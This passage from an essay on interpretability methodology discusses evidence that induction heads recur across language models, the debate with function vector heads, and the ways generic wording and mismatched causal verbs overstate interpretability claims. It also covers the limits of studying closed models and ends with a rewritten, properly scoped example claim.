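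A researcher who ran only the first test could have reported that networks of both sizes have heads for resolving ambiguity. The ablations would have seemed to confirm this, and in one sense they do, because the small network uses its heads to resolve ambiguity when the clue is in the right place. But only the larger network has heads that seem to find the clue wherever it is. A claim that a component does the same job in two networks needs tests like these, on inputs where rival descriptions of that job predict different results.

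### The record of induction heads

Researchers have checked more language models for induction heads than for most other components. Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in 2020, based mainly on image networks. The first account of induction heads in two-layer transformers appeared in 2021, and in 2022 Olsson and colleagues looked for them in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

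Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every network with more than one layer. The heads formed early, in a short stretch of training in which the networks also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They also altered some networks so that the key at each position could include part of the previous token's key, which supplies a trace of the previous token without an earlier head. Then even one-layer networks formed induction heads and showed the same sudden improvement. This experiment gave stronger evidence than another dozen ordinary networks would have, because it tested the reason for expecting the heads to appear.

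The study's count of 34 networks is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 34 included the one-layer networks, and a single company had trained them all, with one run of each design, so the count does not support the lower limit of 92 per cent that 34 successes in a random draw would give. Other groups have since filled some of these gaps by finding heads that pass the behavioural test in models from several developers, including the three in the 2025 study of artificial sequences described at the start. Mamba, which does not use attention, has something similar. For published transformers of ordinary size, trained on ordinary text, the claim that induction heads exist is about as well supported as any claim about a component.

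In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt challenged Olsson and colleagues' bolder proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning (the ability to use earlier text). In 12 language models, they compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples illustrates.

The prompt "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" shows why copying heads and function vector heads might differ. The right continuation is "short", which hasn't appeared yet, so a head that copies whatever followed last time has nothing to copy. A function vector head can pass on something like "give the opposite", which later layers can use to produce "short".

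Yin and Steinhardt found that switching off function vector heads made models much worse at learning tasks from a few examples, while switching off induction heads did less harm. Some heads scored highly as both types, and when the researchers switched off only the induction heads that were not also function vector heads, performance hardly suffered. Earlier ablation studies may therefore have overestimated the role of induction heads by switching off the overlapping heads too. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a network learn the more complex one. If so, induction heads help the ability develop even where they no longer carry it out.

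The two sides were partly measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a network predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A network can improve on that measure just by repeating names and phrases from earlier in the text, which induction heads do well. Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples. Induction heads could contribute much to the first measure and little to the second. How much they contribute also depends on what counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some of these heads match similar items as well as identical ones, and a head that matched "tall" with "big" because both are adjectives of size would be doing more than copying.

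Also in 2025, and consistent with this picture, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that some heads copy individual tokens while others copy the meaning of whole words. When they switched off the token-copying heads, language models tended to paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Literal induction heads therefore still seem to be needed for copying text word for word, including nonsense, which has no meaning to copy.

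Yin and Steinhardt found that the larger models depended most clearly on function vector heads. Induction heads were easiest to find and trace in small transformers. Someone who had studied only those would have been right to expect induction heads in larger ones too, but would have overestimated how much of the larger models' learning from examples induction heads explain.

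## Wording and checking the claim

A researcher can test a claim carefully and still overstate it when reporting it. "Induction heads copy repeated tokens" leaves out how many induction heads do so, in which networks and on what text. Linguists call this kind of sentence a generic. It describes a whole category, usually in the present tense, without a word such as "all", "most" or "some".

### Sentences without a quantity

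A generic can be true despite exceptions. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example "boys play with trucks", which remains true when someone meets a boy who doesn't, whereas that one boy makes "all boys play with trucks" false. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) points out that people also need very little evidence to accept a generic. But when they read one, they tend to apply it to nearly every member of the category. A writer who has seen six heads out of ten copy tokens may therefore feel entitled to use the generic, and a reader may take it to cover all ten.

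The sentence about induction heads can also be read as a claim about either a distribution or a causal regularity, which Waters distinguishes. Someone defending it against an exception can switch between the two readings without noticing.

DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, measured how often psychologists use generics. They read the titles, abstracts and highlights of 1,149 articles published in 11 journals in 2015 and 2016, and found at least one generic in 89 per cent of the articles. The share of sentences was much lower. In TheScienceBreaker's *how scientists communicate*, a summary for general readers, the researchers report that on average 16 per cent of the abstract sentences they could classify were generic, and that shorter formats had more. They found no link between generic wording and sample size. Readers often lacked the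 information to work out the limits of a claim themselves. UC Santa Cruz's *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings* (2019) reports that 73 per cent of the articles did not mention the participants' race or ethnicity, and 79 per cent did not mention their income.

In three further studies by DeJesus and colleagues, 1,578 participants judged results more important and more generalizable when the wording was generic. Maureen Callanan, one of the researchers, recommends the past tense, as in "what the 5-year-olds in this study did", but the tense alone is not enough. A commenter on the blog post *Recently in the sister blog* (2020) noticed that the study's own abstract reports what "readers" judged, although the participants were online workers and undergraduates.

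*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, interpreted the same findings. Each rated 18 conclusions from psychology and biomedicine, some written as generics, some in the past tense and some hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. Participants also found the past tense very slightly more credible than the generic.

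For generics, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points below laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 below. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points above laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 above. These differences are modest, and some participants may have been rating how broad a sentence sounded rather than how much they believed it. Still, they are a reason for interpretability researchers not to rely on readers to supply missing limits. Colleagues may do so, but a policymaker who reads the abstract or a language model's summary of it probably won't.

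It is better to state the quantity and population a claim covers, for example "in all nine networks we examined", than to hedge the claim. Hedging changes how sure the writer sounds but doesn't specify the population. "Induction heads might copy repeated tokens" is as vague about which heads are meant as "Induction heads copy repeated tokens". One participant complained that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The researcher can draw a wider conclusion in a separate sentence, where readers can see that it is an inference.

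### Matching the verb to the evidence

A claim can also be too strong about the one network that researchers studied. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims and evidence by three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Level | Question about an induction head H | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Is H active when the network repeats a phrase? | Recordings of activity |
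| Interventional | Does switching H off make repetition rarer on average? | Ablation |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would the network have repeated the phrase with H switched off? | Tests of whether H was necessary |

Evidence at one level is not enough for a claim at a higher one. For example, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activity. If a probe can predict whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the activity contains that information, but the network may never use it. Writing "the network encodes plurality" suggests that the network does use it. To find out, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether the network's grammar changes.

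Anyone with a network's weights can run the same prompt twice, with H on and with H off, whereas a doctor cannot both give one patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about networks as largely unverifiable at present, but for a single prompt this seems too pessimistic. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, because the result may depend on what the experimenter puts in place of H's output and on whether later heads are free to compensate.

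Many claims go too far by moving from "this component is sufficient" to "this is the mechanism". A common experiment is activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activity from one run of the network into another and watch the output. Suppose that two heads, H and K, can each copy "sat" in the sentence about the cat, with these invented results:

| Heads working | Probability of "sat" |
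|---|---|
| H and K | 0.90 |
| H only | 0.85 |
| K only | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Restoring H when neither head works raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.85, so H is sufficient for most of the effect. Switching H off when both work lowers it only from 0.90 to 0.85, so H is not necessary. A researcher who ran only the first test might call H "the head that copies", and one who ran only the second might dismiss it. Joshi and colleagues endorse Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's recommendation to test in both directions. A component that passes both tests still need not be unique, since the network may have another route that neither test activated. It is therefore safer to write "a circuit" than "the circuit" until someone has searched for alternatives.

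Writers also often generalize from the tested prompts to all prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a network's knowledge that fail when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that stop working on a new kind of text. They recommend averaging an effect over a stated set of inputs, then varying the prompt templates and the ablation method. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful to a particular network over a particular distribution of data, to the extent that the intermediate steps it predicts match the network's own. A writer who calls an explanation faithful therefore needs to state both the network and the data.

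A sentence can pass all these checks and still be too broad. In "Switching off induction heads reduces copying in language models", the verb "reduces" fits ablation evidence exactly, but the claim covers every language model.

### How often published claims outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. They counted "predicts" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent had wording at a higher level than the method. Most of these were one level too high, but 12.4 per cent of all the claims were two levels too high, as when researchers use a probe and conclude that the network "encodes" something.

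On average, 64 per cent of claims had a gap in papers that set out to discover circuits, compared with 35 per cent in applied papers. The rate was 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the original ratings with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus, then rated the same claims again from identical instructions. They found overclaiming in 34 to 66 per cent of the claims. Opus found it in 42 per cent, nearly 12 points below the original figure, but it had fewer tools and less human guidance in that round.

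Joshi and colleagues measured agreement between the seven raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, and all seven raters chose the same level of wording for only 34 per cent of the claims. The raters were models trained on overlapping text, so they could agree because of a shared bias. A check of 43 claims, a small part of the sample, against the original papers found that 84 per cent needed no correction. Most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared.

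The rate also depends on what the verbs mean, which is unsettled. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on "the" or on a conventional verb, the figure fell to 47.0 per cent. They also classify "encodes" in two different ways. Their instructions to raters treat it as a counterfactual verb, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. An author could follow the checklist, write "encodes" about a probe, and have the audit mark the sentence as two levels too strong. To learn what readers take the word to mean, someone would have to ask them, as Peters and colleagues did with generics.

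The audit is reasonable evidence that strong wording is common in the papers it covers, but weak evidence for any exact rate. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They ignored hedges when rating claims, and several groups had replicated the results of one of the papers with overstated wording.

The checklist is useful even if nobody establishes the rate. Authors state what they measured, the level of their method and the level of their claim, and revise the claim if its level is higher than the method's. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying. The sample answer to the last item limits a finding to English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

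### Claims about closed networks

Checks like these require access to the network. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider what researchers can infer without it. They define a closed system as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight network is one that anybody can download and run. The researchers describe three obstacles to research on closed systems.

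A language model product may change without notice. Performance at judging whether a number is prime differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model may also be only one part of the product, alongside hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced an answer. Finally, the product returns only text, but many tests need the probabilities of particular words or the activity inside the network.

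| Aim | Closed system | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system did something once | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a system behaves | Enough only in principle | Enough |
| Compare systems | Enough only in principle | Enough |
| Identify mechanisms inside | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

The first row is an existence proof, a claim that at least one system behaved in a certain way at a certain time. One documented case refutes "no language model can do this", and it can alert people to a harm. But writers can easily overstate an existence proof as a general claim. If a system continued one sequence on Tuesday, saying that it "can continue sequences" attributes a lasting ability to it and so includes a prediction about Wednesday.

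Michaelov and colleagues turn this distinction into a checklist of three questions for authors.

1. Do any of the main claims state, imply or depend on a generalization about how a network trained by somebody else behaves or works inside? If the paper offers only an existence proof, the other questions do not apply.
2. Is the system clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to test?
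3. Do the authors have enough information about it to justify the claim? A benchmark score may need only the output, whereas an explanation of the score may need the training data.

Suppose an outside researcher wants to know whether a closed commercial product uses induction heads. The earlier inference from a small open network to a larger one relied on reading the probabilities of chosen tokens. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed system that still provides these probabilities, so the researcher would have to run each prompt many times and count the answers. Even then, the result would describe the whole product, including any filters around the network. A filter that blocks long quotations, for instance, could hide the network's ability to copy text.

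The researcher can still report, with the date and version, that the product continued 48 of 50 random sequences. They can also say that if the product contains a transformer trained to predict ordinary text, it probably has induction heads. Evidence from open networks supports that claim, but only the developer can confirm that the product contains such a transformer. If the developer's own staff examine the network and publish their findings, readers learn more, although they have to trust a result that nobody else can check.

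Michaelov and colleagues conclude that findings about closed systems reliably apply only to the runs that researchers tested. This seems right for a benchmark score that can move by tens of points between versions, but too strict for behaviour that hardly varies. If, for two years, every version of several products has continued repeated text, we can reasonably expect the next version to do so too, but we can't infer from this that it will contain any particular circuit.

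When a network has open weights but closed training data, researchers can locate a component and switch it off but may misjudge what it does. A network that completes a nursery rhyme could be copying from earlier in the prompt or recalling the rhyme from training. Testing with random tokens avoids this confusion, since the network is very unlikely to have seen the same sequence before. But no choice of prompts can show which training texts lead to induction heads. To study that, researchers need networks whose developers also release the training data and checkpoints, such as Pythia and OLMo, and preferably versions trained from several random seeds.

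### Whether automation removes the problem

Interpretability is becoming partly automatic, and Trott accepts that this might reduce the need to speculate about networks that nobody has examined. He argues that a theory of generalizability would still be useful even if software could find the circuits in any new network within hours, so that nobody had to infer them from other networks. The theory would show what makes two networks alike, which is part of understanding them. Researchers would also need a vocabulary to make sense of the results from so many networks.

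Both replies are sound, but someone who only wants to know what is in the latest network could dismiss them. That person faces more practical difficulties. The software needs the weights, so it can't help outsiders studying a closed system, or developers who want to predict a training run's result before paying for it. Its user also still has to generalize from the prompts it tested to other prompts.

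The user also has to trust the software on a network where nobody has checked its answers, which is itself a generalization. Joshi and colleagues report that automatic descriptions of features can score well even on random structure, and that the circuit a search returns can depend on how the search started. In their own audit, one language model gave noticeably different rates in two rounds, which is a small reason for caution about automated judgement. Where the weights are available and the software has proved reliable on similar networks, examining the network directly is better than inferring from other cases. The user still has to justify calling the networks similar, as with any claim about a reference class.

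### One claim rewritten

Here is an invented claim of a familiar sort: "Language models encode names in the name-recall circuit." Its subject is a generic, "encode" may be stronger than the evidence, and "the" implies that no other circuit does the job. It also covers every kind of name in every kind of text. Suppose that the study behind it examined nine seeds of one small network. The researchers could write this instead:

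> We examined nine Pythia-160M networks that differ only in their seed. In eight of them, we found a pair of attention heads that helped complete a two-token surname from earlier in the text. We decided in advance to count two pairs as the same component if, in both pairs, the second head gave at least half its attention to the token that followed the current one last time, and erasing the trace from the first head at least halved that attention. Over 1,000 English news stories, switching off the second head in those eight networks lowered the average probability of the surname's second token from 0.80 to 0.35. Switching off a random head in the same layer lowered it to 0.79. If our seeds are a fair sample, at least 57 per cent of networks trained this way have such a pair. We did not test other sizes, designs, training data or languages, and other components may do the same job.

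This is too long for a title, but a title five words longer than the original claim can keep the main limits: "Two attention heads helped complete repeated surnames in eight of nine Pythia-160M networks".
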